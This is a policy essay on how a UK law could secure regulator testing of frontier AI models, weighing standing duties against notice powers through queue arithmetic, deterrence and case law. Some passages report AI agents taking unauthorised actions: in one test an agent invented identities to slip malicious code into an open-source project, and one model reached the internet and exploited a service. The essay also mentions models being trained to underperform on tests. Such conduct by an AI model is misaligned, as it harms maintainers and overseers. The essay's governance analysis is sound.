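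A team that could test 24 models a year could easily handle a narrow duty covering about 14, with an average wait of about five weeks, including testing. Under a broad duty covering 47, its backlog would grow by 23 models a year. AISI's real capacity is unknown. If it could test only the 15 or so models a year it has tested in the past, the average wait would be a year even under the narrow duty. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because AISI chose how many models to test and could move people from research. Still, a duty that looks manageable on average could leave developers waiting for months unless Parliament paid for capacity that would often go unused.

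The BSR uses similar arithmetic. In June it multiplied 43 new applications a week for internal refurbishment by its median time of 28 weeks, and concluded that it should have had about 1,200 in progress. It had 952, probably because so many applications left early as invalid or withdrawn. By the same multiplication, if 20 models a year arrived for testing and spent an average of three months in the system, five would be there at once.

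### Time limits

Parliament could stop the queue from delaying releases by setting a time limit, after which the developer may release the model even if the regulator has not finished. An approval requirement would need the Act to treat the regulator's silence as consent, whereas a duty that covers only access would need it only to set when the developer's obligation to wait ends.

The limit would not add any testers. If it were 30 days, about 72% of models would still be waiting or in testing on day 30 in the queue with 20 arrivals a year, and about 37% in the queue with 12. Both shares would be somewhat lower in practice, because models that left at the limit would make room for those behind them. Developers would avoid the delay, but more models would reach the public with only partial testing by the regulator, or none.

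That may be a good trade for most models, especially if the regulator keeps testing after release, but it would be a bad one for open weights, which a developer cannot recall. The regulator would also stop taking models in order. With five models and 30 days, it would spend most of its time on the one or two that looked most dangerous, and so would use discretion that the law was supposed to exclude.

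The Act would have to define when the time limit starts to run. If it starts when testing begins, a model could wait in the queue indefinitely. If it starts when the developer hands over the model, a developer could use up the time by supplying a version that does not work properly or by answering questions slowly. The time limit should therefore start when the developer provides a working version, and pause while the regulator waits for an answer.

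### How a regulator hears about a model

A regulator with a notice power can avoid a queue of models waiting to be tested by sending fewer notices. But it has difficulty knowing what to ask for, because an unreleased model is a trade secret.

Developers that already cooperate usually tell AISI what is coming, and even in September AISI presumably knew which models it was missing. Other developers may tell it nothing. The regulator could guess when a model is due from their past release dates, or hear about it from journalists, employees or customers with early access. If the law let the regulator ask, a cloud company might tell it that a developer had rented enough computing power to train a large model. That would not show what the developer was training or when it would finish, and a developer with its own data centres would not appear in anyone else's records.

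American officials often know about a model first. But after the White House's request in September, AISI could hardly count on them to tell it about one, and they might not welcome a British notice based on American information.

Incidents are another source, but a poor one. In March 2026 Narayan had to answer a parliamentary question about how AISI received systematic information on incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. In September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked what reporting requirements applied to cases like the Hugging Face hack, and a month later Narayan was still considering the reporting of near misses. Incident reports also arrive after something has gone wrong, whereas early testing is meant to find the danger first.

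The regulator is therefore most likely to miss models from new or uncooperative developers and models that a company uses only internally. It also cannot easily tell how many it has missed. If it has tested six models and found nothing serious, the other models might be safe, or it might not have heard of a dangerous one.

### Choosing by risk or at random

Suppose the regulator knows about 20 models and can test six. It could pick six at random or rank the models by risk, using facts such as the computing power used to train each model, the developer's own test results and what the developer's previous model could do.

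Suppose four of the 20 models are dangerous. Testing six at random would catch 1.2 of them on average (6 × 4/20). If a risk ranking put three of the four in its top six, testing those six would catch three. So ranking usually finds more dangerous models, provided the regulator has some idea what makes a model dangerous.

But the fourth dangerous model may have an ability that nobody expected, and a regulator that only tests for what it already suspects may never find it. Its results would then seem to confirm that the ranking works. Testing a random sample of models gives an unbiased estimate of how many dangerous ones the ranking misses. Random selection also stops officials from favouring or punishing a company, and a developer cannot avoid it by making its model look ordinary. The British tax authority uses both methods, opening most of its enquiries where it suspects a problem and some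 at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid.

A regulator with six tests could choose four models by risk and draw two at random from the other 16. With so few models, it would need several years of random tests before the estimate was reliable. The Act would also have to allow random tests. Lord Clement-Jones's material-risk condition would rule them out, but a "reasonably requires" standard would probably permit them if the regulator's job included checking its own risk ranking.

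Neither method can pick a model that the regulator does not know about.

### When selection deters

Testing some models can also affect how developers treat the rest. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the penalty it expects for breaking it is greater than what it would gain:

chance of selection × chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

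This applies only if there is a rule to break. Suppose the law requires developers to keep a safeguard against hacking, and a developer would gain £4 million by launching without it. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Chance of selection | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Deters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few notices | 30% | 50% | £20m | £3m | No |
| More notices | 50% | 50% | £20m | £5m | Yes |
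| A few notices, larger penalty | 30% | 50% | £30m | £4.5m | Yes |
| Standing duty, thorough tests | 100% | 50% | £20m | £10m | Yes |
| Standing duty, rushed tests | 100% | 15% | £20m | £3m | No |

A standing duty deters best if the regulator can test every model properly. If it can't, a duty may deter no better than a handful of notices, because the regulator would overlook more faults in each model, cancelling out the benefit of testing them all. AISI's warning about low-budget tests suggests this is a real danger. Raising the penalty could strengthen deterrence without extra testers, but a developer will ignore a fine that it does not expect to pay, as 4chan did.

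Deterrence works only on a developer that knows it is breaking the rule. Often the developer will not know what its model can do, and a penalty cannot make it fix a danger it has not noticed. Somebody has to test the model to find such dangers, so the regulator should not skip a model it is worried about just because the overall chance of selection is high enough to deter developers from breaking the rule.

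The chance of selection also depends on whether the regulator knows the model exists. If a developer could keep a model secret 60% of the time, the chance of selection would be at most 40%, even if the regulator sent a notice for every model it heard of. At 40%, with a 50% chance of detection and a £20 million penalty, the developer would expect to lose £4 million, the same amount it stood to gain. A notification duty would raise the chance of selection, at least for developers that obeyed it.

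## Whether a notice power allows arbitrary targeting

A regulator that sends notices to only some developers can target them arbitrarily, which means choosing a company for a reason unrelated to the law's purpose, or for no reason, while leaving similar companies alone. For example, it would be arbitrary to choose a developer because its chief executive embarrassed a minister, whereas choosing one because its new model used far more computing power than its last would be selecting by risk.

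The government could also favour a company by never sending it a notice. Ministers might want the company to build a data centre in Britain, or officials might keep testing the developers they already know and put off approaching one they don't. Favouritism can harm the public more than harassment does, because a dangerous model may go untested. The company that benefits also will not complain.

A standing duty leaves less room for both, since officials do not choose who owes access. Under a notice power, the room for both depends largely on how far the courts would check the regulator's choices.

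### The direction against Bank Mellat

On 9 October 2009 the Treasury directed everyone in the British financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank. The Treasury used a power in the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 and said the bank had connections with Iran's nuclear and ballistic missile programmes (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013). The bank denied this. The direction effectively closed the bank's British operations (Brick Court Chambers, 2013) but did not apply to other Iranian banks.

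Bank Mellat won its appeal on two grounds before a nine-judge UK Supreme Court in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013).

By five votes to four, the court held that singling out Bank Mellat was irrational and disproportionate. The Treasury feared that access to London's markets might help Iran develop nuclear weapons, but that risk was inherent in international banking. InsureReinsure (2013) explains that the direction did not justify treating the bank differently from other Iranian banks, which were just as likely to have customers involved in the weapons programme. In the leading judgment, Lord Sumption called the direction "irrational in its incidence" (quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles*).

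The other ground was procedural, as the Treasury had not warned the bank or let it respond before making the direction. The Hindu reported that Lord Sumption called the duty to give warning and a chance to respond before using a "draconian" power "one of the oldest principles of what would now be called public law". The bank won this point by six votes to three, according to McNair International's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*.

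The judges largely agreed on the test for proportionality, which Lord Reed set out, but he and three others thought the direction passed it. They thought that cutting off one bank could still hinder a weapons programme, and that ministers deserved some latitude in judging whether it would. Lords Hope, Reed and Carnwath dissented on procedure because they were broadly satisfied with the bank's right under the Act to challenge the direction in court afterwards. That remedy was slow, as the Supreme Court ruled more than three and a half years after the direction.

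### A notice to one of four developers

If four developers were about to release similar models and the regulator sent a notice to only one, that developer could cite *Bank Mellat*, but the case would help it less than it first appears. Excluding one bank did little to serve the Treasury's purpose if the weapons programme could use another. Testing one developer's model, however, shows the regulator whether that model is dangerous, which serves its purpose even if it tests no others. Having staff for only one test is also a rational reason to send only one notice.

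B would have a much stronger case if the regulator suspended B's model and left three equally dangerous ones on sale. Anyone who wanted to misuse B's model could switch to C's, much as a customer of Bank Mellat could switch banks.

A court might also require less consultation before two weeks of testing than before a measure that closes a business. B should still expect some chance to object, unless the Act excluded it.

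B could argue instead that the regulator must treat similar companies equally. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument in *R (on the application of Gallaher Group Ltd and others)* (2018). In April 2008 the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition authority, accused 13 parties of breaking competition law in an investigation into tobacco prices. Gallaher, Somerfield and TM Retail were among those that settled. TM Retail also obtained an oral assurance that it would benefit if another company appealed successfully. Other companies later won an appeal, and the authority repaid TM Retail's penalty with interest but refused to repay Gallaher and Somerfield.

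The court unanimously upheld the refusal. Lord Carnwath said that domestic law "does not recognise equal treatment as a distinct principle of administrative law", as New Law Journal (2018) reported. Consistency still matters as part of rationality. Carter, in *Public and regulatory*, writes that an authority should treat like cases alike unless it has a valid reason not to, and that judges will ask only whether its view of the reason was rational. The authority's assurance to TM Retail gave it a reason to treat that company differently, even though Lord Sumption thought the assurance "unwisely given", according to Administrative Law Matters' *"Unfairness" in Administrative Law*.

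It would therefore not be enough for B to show that C received no notice. *Gallaher* also suggests a way the regulator could defend favouritism in court. If an official had privately assured C that the regulator would not send a notice for its next model, the regulator might give that assurance as its reason for treating B differently. AISI's access has always rested on private understandings with developers, so an Act should require the regulator to publish any promise not to send a notice.

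The third case concerns the purpose for which Parliament gave a power. In *Padfield and Others v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the prices they received under a national milk marketing scheme. The minister could send their complaint to a committee of investigation but refused, partly because he would have been expected to act if the committee agreed with them. The House of Lords held that the refusal was unlawful. Lord Reid reasoned that Parliament must have meant the minister to use his discretion "to promote the policy and objects of the Act" (quoted in Dobson, *Threads of Steel*).

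*Padfield* would protect B from a notice that punished it for criticising a minister. The case was about a refusal to use a power, so a competitor could also rely on it to ask a court to rule that the regulator was sparing C to protect an investment deal. The competitor would struggle to prove this, because a busy regulator can nearly always say that another model was more urgent.

| Reason for choosing B | Would it probably survive in court? |
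|---|---|
| B's model used three times as much computing power as its last, and the others' did not | Yes |
| B's name came up in a draw among the four | Yes, if the Act allows random tests |
| B refused to give access voluntarily | Yes, if the aim is to test the model rather than to punish B |
| B has a London office and the others do not | Perhaps, because the regulator can enforce the notice, but companies with no British office would then escape testing |
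| B's chief executive criticised a minister | No, under *Padfield* |
| The regulator cannot give one | Probably not, under *Bank Mellat* |

An official who issues a notice for a bad reason can usually state an acceptable reason in it. B would then need internal emails or a pattern of earlier decisions to show the real reason.

### What others infer from a notice

A notice can damage a company before anyone has tested its model, because customers and investors may infer that the regulator knows something they don't. Under some assumptions, their worry would be justified.

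Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are worrying. The regulator sends notices for 80 of those and for 90 of the other 900. It has sent 170 notices, 80 of them for worrying models:

chance that a model with a notice is worrying = 80 ÷ 170 ≈ 47%

Someone who knew nothing about a model would put the chance that it is worrying at 10%, and learning that it had received a notice would raise that to 47%. Of the models with notices, 80 are worrying and 90 are harmless, so a customer that stopped using all of them would drop more harmless models than worrying ones.

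Passing the test would only partly restore the model's reputation. If the testers catch half of the worrying models that receive notices, the other 40 pass along with the 90 harmless ones, so 31% of the models that pass (40 out of 130) are still worrying. A pass would be more reassuring under a standing duty, because the regulator would not have picked the model out first. If it tested all 1,000 models and again caught half of the worrying ones, 50 worrying models and 900 harmless ones would pass, so about 5% of the models that passed would be worrying.

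These figures are invented, and the effect depends on outsiders believing that the regulator chooses who receives a notice based on risk. The more they trust its judgement, the more harm an official could do by sending a notice for a bad reason.

Adding random notices would make a notice weaker evidence that a model is worrying. Suppose the regulator also selected at random a fifth of the 830 models it had not picked. This would add four worrying models and 162 harmless ones, making 84 worrying models out of 336. The chance that a model given a notice is worrying would fall from 47% to 25%, but the regulator would have to run almost twice as many tests.

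Keeping notices secret would protect developers' reputations more cheaply. But a company cannot contest unequal treatment that it cannot see.

### The notice to Apple

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a communications company a technical capability notice, which can require it to keep the ability to hand over users' data. In February 2025 Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users. This feature stores the keys to iCloud data on customers' devices, so Apple cannot read the data. News reports said Apple had received a notice, but the government refused to confirm or deny this for almost two years, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

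Apple brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases. The government at first wanted to keep the claim secret, but the tribunal revealed its existence and subject in April 2025. The tribunal later dismissed the claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges who heard the arguments over secrecy that September, describe a hearing in three parts. The first was open to the public. The judges excluded campaign groups, which had their own claim, from the second. They also excluded Apple from the third, where a barrister assisting the tribunal argued in the interests of the absent parties.

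On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew this. The judges have not decided whether the notice was lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson defended the powers as "subject to strict safeguards" and said the notice only required Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

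Apple knew about its own notice and could challenge it. But if Google had received one, it could not have said so, which makes it very hard for Apple to argue that the home secretary singled Apple out. Bank Mellat did not have this problem, because other Iranian banks were still openly doing business in London.

Secrecy also limited whom Apple could ask for help. In a letter quoted by the judges, two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that the British government had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. A developer with a secret access notice might likewise need permission from the government that issued it before asking its own government to intervene.

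### Directions about a company that may not know

Ministers could issue the government's proposed directions on risky suppliers without the supplier knowing. Under the amendments in UK Parliament's August list, they would normally have to consult both the supplier and its customer first, but they could skip this and withhold their reasons if they considered that national security required it. They could also forbid the customer to disclose that the direction existed.

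Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, compares the proposed power with the law ministers used to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks. That law required ministers to designate a supplier publicly before acting against it. The new power would not require them to do this or to send the supplier a copy of the direction. Ministers would have to publish a notice naming the company that received the direction, but not necessarily the supplier, and could withhold details for security or commercial reasons.

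An AI developer could be the supplier. If ministers told five energy companies to stop using B's model, B would lose five customers and might never learn why. B would be even less likely to learn whether ministers had given similar directions about C. The Supreme Court required advance warning in *Bank Mellat*, but that might not help B, because Lord Sumption accepted that an Act could expressly exclude a duty to consult.

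There is an argument for some secrecy, since a hostile supplier could exploit advance warning. The government had other ways to let Parliament check directions, though. In a February letter about the directions already in the Bill, it said it would lay copies in Parliament by default. If security prevented that, members might read them in private rooms or ministers might brief individual shadow ministers (quoted in Parallel Parliament, 2026). For the supplier directions, it instead proposed a published notice and an annual report, which the *Memorandum from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) presents as ways to scrutinise the power.

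The Bill was not yet law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

An access notice would rarely need as much secrecy. The developer has to know about the notice to comply with it. The regulator may have good reason to hide which dangerous ability it is looking for, and the developer may want to keep an unreleased model secret, but neither reason justifies concealing for years that the regulator sent a notice.

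### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

An American dispute in early 2026 is better evidence of how a national security power can become part of a political quarrel. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by announcing that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with foreign adversaries. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as with the department. OpenAI almost immediately reached its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

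Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in the federal court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction against them, finding that Anthropic was likely to show they were unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different statute while it considered the case. Neither court made a final ruling on whether the government had acted lawfully.

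The government argued that a supplier that might restrict its model during a military operation was a real risk. Officials can believe that and also want to punish a critic, so motive is hard to prove. The dispute is weak evidence of how often a British regulator would abuse access notices, because the power concerned military purchasing rather than testing, and American protections for speech have no exact British equivalent. It does make the possibility of abuse harder to dismiss, because the target was a leading developer that already worked with its own government. It also suggests that courts can intervene within weeks when a company knows what officials have done to it and why.

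### A standing duty aimed at one company

Supporters of notices can reply that a standing duty may also target one company. Suppose the largest models from companies A, B, C and D took 5, 4, 3 and 2 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A threshold of 4.5 × 10²⁶ would cover only A. Any compute threshold that spared A would also spare the others, but a minister who wanted to spare only A could use a different measure, such as revenue from British customers.

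Lawmakers sometimes single out companies openly. The 2024 American law that required TikTok's sale or removal from app stores named both TikTok and its owner, ByteDance. The British supplier amendments would let ministers set up a scheme requiring companies to refer certain purchases to the government. Ministers could define those purchases by "the identity of the vendor". Every company in the scheme would have the same duty, but ministers could limit it to purchases from one supplier.

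British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so A would have little legal protection if the Act itself set the threshold. It would have more if a minister set the threshold in regulations, which courts can quash. The direction against Bank Mellat was in a statutory instrument, the form that regulations usually take, as JD Supra notes, and the court quashed it.

A threshold aimed at A would at least be public. A could object while Parliament was debating it, and economists or journalists could ask why it was 4.5 rather than 3.5. It would also apply to B as soon as B trained a large enough model, so a minister who wanted to burden only A would have to keep changing the law. An official with a notice power could burden only A by not sending B a notice.

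### Reasons, published records and random draws

A duty to give reasons would make a baseless notice harder to send. *Bank Mellat* suggests that the reasons should explain why the regulator chose this developer rather than a similar one. Saying that the model may be dangerous would not be enough if the same were true of other developers' models. If publishing the full reasons would expose a security weakness, the regulator could give the developer a summary and show the rest to a tribunal.

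Secret evidence does not always affect a court's decision. In *Bank Mellat*, the Supreme Court held a closed hearing at the Treasury's request, but the judges found nothing in the lower court's secret judgment that could have affected their reasoning on the main appeal, according to McNair International.

A regulator could favour a company by not sending it a notice, and the reasons it gives for its other notices would not reveal this. To detect favouritism, someone has to look at the models the regulator did not test. A judge who approved each notice in advance, as already happens with technical capability notices, would see only the companies the regulator had chosen. An annual review by someone with access to the full list of known models would be more useful.

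Published statistics would help only if they were detailed enough. The annual report on supplier directions would give the number of directions and the kinds of services involved. A similar report on AI might show that the regulator had sent five notices to model developers, but not that all five had gone to B. It should list each frontier developer, the models it had released and which of those models the regulator had tested, either with the developer's agreement or under a notice. Publishing this after the models' release would protect commercial secrets and let B compare its treatment with that of other developers.

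Even a full record would expose harassment sooner than favouritism. Suppose the regulator sends one notice at a time and each of the four developers is equally likely to receive it. The chance that B receives the first three is only 1.6% (¼ × ¼ × ¼), so B would have grounds for suspicion. But the chance that C receives none of the first five is 24% (¾ × ¾ × ¾ × ¾ × ¾), and it would take 11 notices for that chance to fall below 5%. If the regulator normally chose by risk, the record would be even harder to interpret, because C might have been passed over for making safer models.

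Drawing lots would be fairer when the regulator has no good reason to choose one developer over another. The regulator could still select the riskiest models first, then draw lots only among those it could not rank by risk. B could ask why the regulator had put it in the draw, but not why its name had come up. Someone outside the regulator should check the list before the draw, since an official who wanted to protect C could otherwise leave C out.

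## Whether each form keeps up as models change

A fair draw needs a complete list of frontier models, and what belongs on it changes every few months. An access law drafted in 2026 might still be in force in 2036, when the models and their developers could be very different.

Developers already need less computing power than before to reach a given capability. They use new models internally before releasing them, and they update released ones often. Companies also turn models into agents by giving them tools, such as a web browser, that let them do things the model alone cannot. New kinds of developer are appearing too, such as firms that fine-tune someone else's model and have never trained a large one.

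### Why compute thresholds age

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations would be far above the European threshold and just below the Californian one.

Compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, and more of it has usually produced a more capable model. But a fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways.

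One is that dangerous models can fall below it. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years:

8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

The halving time could be anywhere from five to 14 months, which would make the wait between 17 and 47 months. Even 47 months is less time than many governments take to replace a law.

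The threshold also covers more and more models, because developers keep training larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Many of them would be unremarkable by then. The regulator could be testing dozens of these models while the developer of a smaller, more dangerous one had no duty to provide access.

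Prices have fallen faster than training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of running a model, so it can't show how fast a training threshold goes out of date. Running costs also fall when chips improve or companies cut their prices, and a developer may use more compute in training to get a small model that is cheap to run. Lower running costs still matter for safety, because many models do better when they have longer to work on a problem, and a training threshold doesn't count that extra work.

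### Other ways to set the threshold

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. They expected a threshold of one-tenth of that run to cover 14 to 16 models a year, about as many as AISI has been testing. The regulator would have to publish the current threshold, since developers often keep the size of their training runs secret.

A moving threshold deals with the growing number of large models, but it misses more of the dangerous models that can be trained with less compute. If the largest run grew from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶, even though dangerous capabilities were taking less compute to train. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness because it lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

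Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on capability, which is closer to what they are worried about. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it is over the threshold, and Lord Clement-Jones's material-risk condition has the same problem. The law could require developers to run a short set of standard tests on every model and give the regulator access if the score is high enough. Short tests can miss abilities, though, and a developer could train its model to do badly on them. Officials would also have to replace the tests as models improved.

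A third option is to cover developers rather than models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for this and suggests triggers such as how much a company spends on AI research and development. The duties could then extend to a covered company's internal models and updates without counting training operations. But a spending trigger could miss a new company that builds a very capable model on a small budget. SB 53 combines compute and revenue thresholds, applying some duties to every developer with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and others only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

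### Testing a model or an agent

None of these thresholds determines what the developer must hand over. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that a testing law would have to specify whether it covers only the base model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access.

AISI's own tests show why this matters. Over four days in July, it ran agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 122 times. In ten of those runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried unsuccessfully to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, inventing online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it.

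AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour. But testers who had only the model, without internet access, could not have seen an agent approach a real maintainer. A duty to give access to "the model" might therefore be too narrow, and an Act should let testers run it with the tools that customers or the developer's own staff will use.

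### The case for notices

The argument that notices adapt better starts from the premise that nobody drafting a law today can foresee all the changes that will matter. This premise is hard to dispute, since a duty written in 2023 would probably have described access to a chatbot.

It then assumes that a standing duty fixes its scope, trigger and kind of access in advance, so an unforeseen change can leave a dangerous model outside the duty. This is true of anything written into the Act itself, as with California's threshold. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

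The last premise is that a regulator with a notice power decides these details when it sends the notice, using what it knows by then. It could request access to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations because similar models had proved dangerous, or to an agent that a developer was about to deploy on its own systems. A notice might take a fortnight, compared with a year or more for a new Act.

This premise is the weakest, because a notice can apply only to what its Act covers. For example, the NIS Regulations, Britain's existing cyber-security rules, gave regulators powers to demand information by notice and to inspect companies. Regulators could not use those powers on managed service providers, the firms that run other companies' IT, because the regulations did not cover them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring those firms in, but *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber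 threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that it has been in development for more than five years.

An AI law could have the same trouble if it allowed notices only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or only for models that a company was about to sell. Parliament could avoid this by allowing notices for any AI system. But a broader power would let an official single out more companies, so a notice power broad enough to keep up as models change also needs the strongest protections against arbitrary use.

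### Updating a duty by regulations

A standing duty can also be updated as models change. Parliament could put the duty in the Act and let ministers change its details by regulations, as they already can for the sectors in which investors must notify the government of acquisitions. Similarly, the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new Act. It can also extend the rule to a model below the threshold after considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of business users, which adds some discretion.

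Clause 29 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let British ministers update the NIS rules without a new Act. Narayan told MPs in February that the government had no way to do this, and that the rules had "remained static" while the threats changed (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 29*, 2026). He called the clause "the key pillar of the Bill's future-proofing powers". Ministers could use it only to protect the country's most critical activities, and the Bill caps the fines they could introduce for companies at £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater.

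| Change | Standing duty | Notice power |
|---|---|---|
| Less compute for the same capability | Ministers lower the threshold. | The regulator asks for a smaller model, if the Act sets no minimum size. |
| Models become agents | Ministers add tools and permissions to the required access. | The notice lists the tools, if the Act allows more than access to the model. |
| Internal use before release | Ministers add an earlier trigger, if the Act lets them. | The regulator can ask at any stage, if it knows the model exists. |
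| Frequent updates | Ministers define which updates count. | The regulator picks the updates that worry it. |
| New kinds of developer | Ministers widen the class of companies bound. | The regulator sends the newcomer a notice, if the Act covers it. |

Notices are quicker than standing duties in every row of the table. Narayan told MPs that new regulations would need "deep consultation", which usually takes months. But an updated duty binds every developer in the class it covers, including those the regulator doesn't know about.

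The delay matters less for gradual changes. If new regulations take nine months and the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, that compute falls by a factor of about 2.2 (2 to the power of 9/8) before the regulations arrive. Ministers could therefore set the threshold 2.2 times lower than they thought necessary, and it would still be low enough when the next regulations arrived, though this would mean some extra testing. Such a margin would not help with a sudden change, such as a new type of agent that makes small models dangerous. A notice would be much more useful in that case.

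### The government's AI-agent clause

The clause that the government tabled on 19 October, and that the Lords agreed to add to the Bill on 26 October, leaves even more to regulations. It concerns incidents in which people lose "oversight or control" of an "AI agent", but ministers would define both terms in regulations after consulting industry.

The clause therefore does not yet create a standing duty or a notice power. Ministers might use the regulations to require every company in scope to report a loss of control, or to let an official demand answers after a serious one. On Smith's reading, they could also impose sanctions on developers that refused an inspection or a test.

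It is unclear how many developers the clause would reach. At the Bill's second reading in January, a minister called its scope "tight" and said it focused on essential services whose failure would threaten lives, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. In October Narayan likewise presented the AI changes as a way to "better protect essential services against emerging threats". The clause could reach more widely if, as Smith argues, developers could count as critical suppliers. Both accounts could be right, because the purpose may be narrow but an energy company may well use the same few models as everyone else.

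The definitions matter just as much. If the regulations said that people lose control of an agent whenever it goes beyond its instructions, AISI's ten July runs would qualify, and so might a coding assistant deleting the wrong file. If they instead required that nobody could stop the agent, the July runs might not qualify, since AISI could presumably have switched the agents off. The Hugging Face hack would meet the first definition, but whether it met the second would depend on how quickly OpenAI could have stopped its agents. "AI agent" is no easier to define. A definition based on using tools would include any chatbot that can search the web. If the definition were based on acting without human approval, whether a system met it might depend on a setting that each customer chooses.

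However its terms are defined, the clause would not provide pre-deployment access, because an incident has to happen first. It would also miss some of the dangers AISI looks for. A model that helped a user make a biological weapon would be doing what the user asked, so nobody would have lost control of it.

But incidents can also happen before release. According to eWeek, Meta disclosed on 6 August that one of its models had reached the internet and exploited a weakness in an outside service after a mistake in a test by the security firm Irregular. The regulations might let officials examine a model after such an incident, even if the public could not yet use it. But they would be investigating only that failure, and would have no right to see the developer's next model.

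The Bill was still going between the two Houses in early December. Even if it passes soon, the consultation makes it unlikely that developers will have any duties under the clause before 2027.

### Leaving the substance to ministers

Critics call an Act that leaves most of its substance to regulations "skeleton legislation". They object that MPs vote on the Act without knowing what it will require, and have little control once they find out. Regulations stand unless one House objects under the "negative" procedure, while the stricter "affirmative" procedure requires both Houses to approve them. The Commons almost never rejects any. If a minister defined "AI agent" so broadly that it covered most modern software, MPs who disliked the definition would have to accept it or reject the whole set of regulations.

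The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee judges, among other things, whether a bill's provisions "inappropriately delegate legislative power", according to a UK Parliament report. In *Democracy Denied?* (2021), the committee argued that governments had come to rely too heavily on skeleton bills and that such bills should be exceptional.

The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *7th Report* (2026) covered the cyber bill in July. In response to one of its recommendations, Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing a power to change, by regulations, what ministers must include in their reports on how the legislation is working (the amendment is in UK Parliament's September list). The power was small, but it would have let ministers change the contents of reports that serve as a check on them. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, had told the Commons committee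 that he accepted ministers needed to act quickly but wanted them to report regularly on how they used these powers.

The report came out three months before the government tabled the AI-agent clause, so it does not cover the clause. But the committee's general view seems to count against it, because almost everything about the clause depends on two terms that Parliament has not defined.

The trade association techUK (2026) raised a related concern, that the Bill relies heavily on regulations to settle its scope and what regulators will expect. Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, asked Narayan how the government would decide when a risk needed a new legal duty rather than new guidance. Narayan pointed to the Bill's purposes and to consultation, but gave no test that companies could apply themselves.

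The government replies that technology changes too fast for Acts of Parliament to keep up. Narayan denied that clause 29 was "a carte blanche" and argued that relying on Acts had left essential services exposed. The Lords' National Resilience Committee also complained in November that the government's legislative programme was "not keeping pace" with threats to the country, as Martin reported.

That reply is convincing for a compute threshold, which everyone expects to become outdated, but less convincing for "oversight or control". People disagree about what should count as losing control of an agent partly because they disagree about how much risk companies should be allowed to take, and Parliament is the right place to settle that. The Act could define the term broadly and leave only technical detail to regulations. Parliament could still vote on urgent regulations, because an Act can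 let them take effect at once and lapse unless both Houses approve them within a few weeks.

Anyone who objects to ministers setting a threshold by regulations should be at least as wary of a bare notice power, because Parliament may never see the notices. Each notice, however, binds only one company.

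## Notifying every case and examining some

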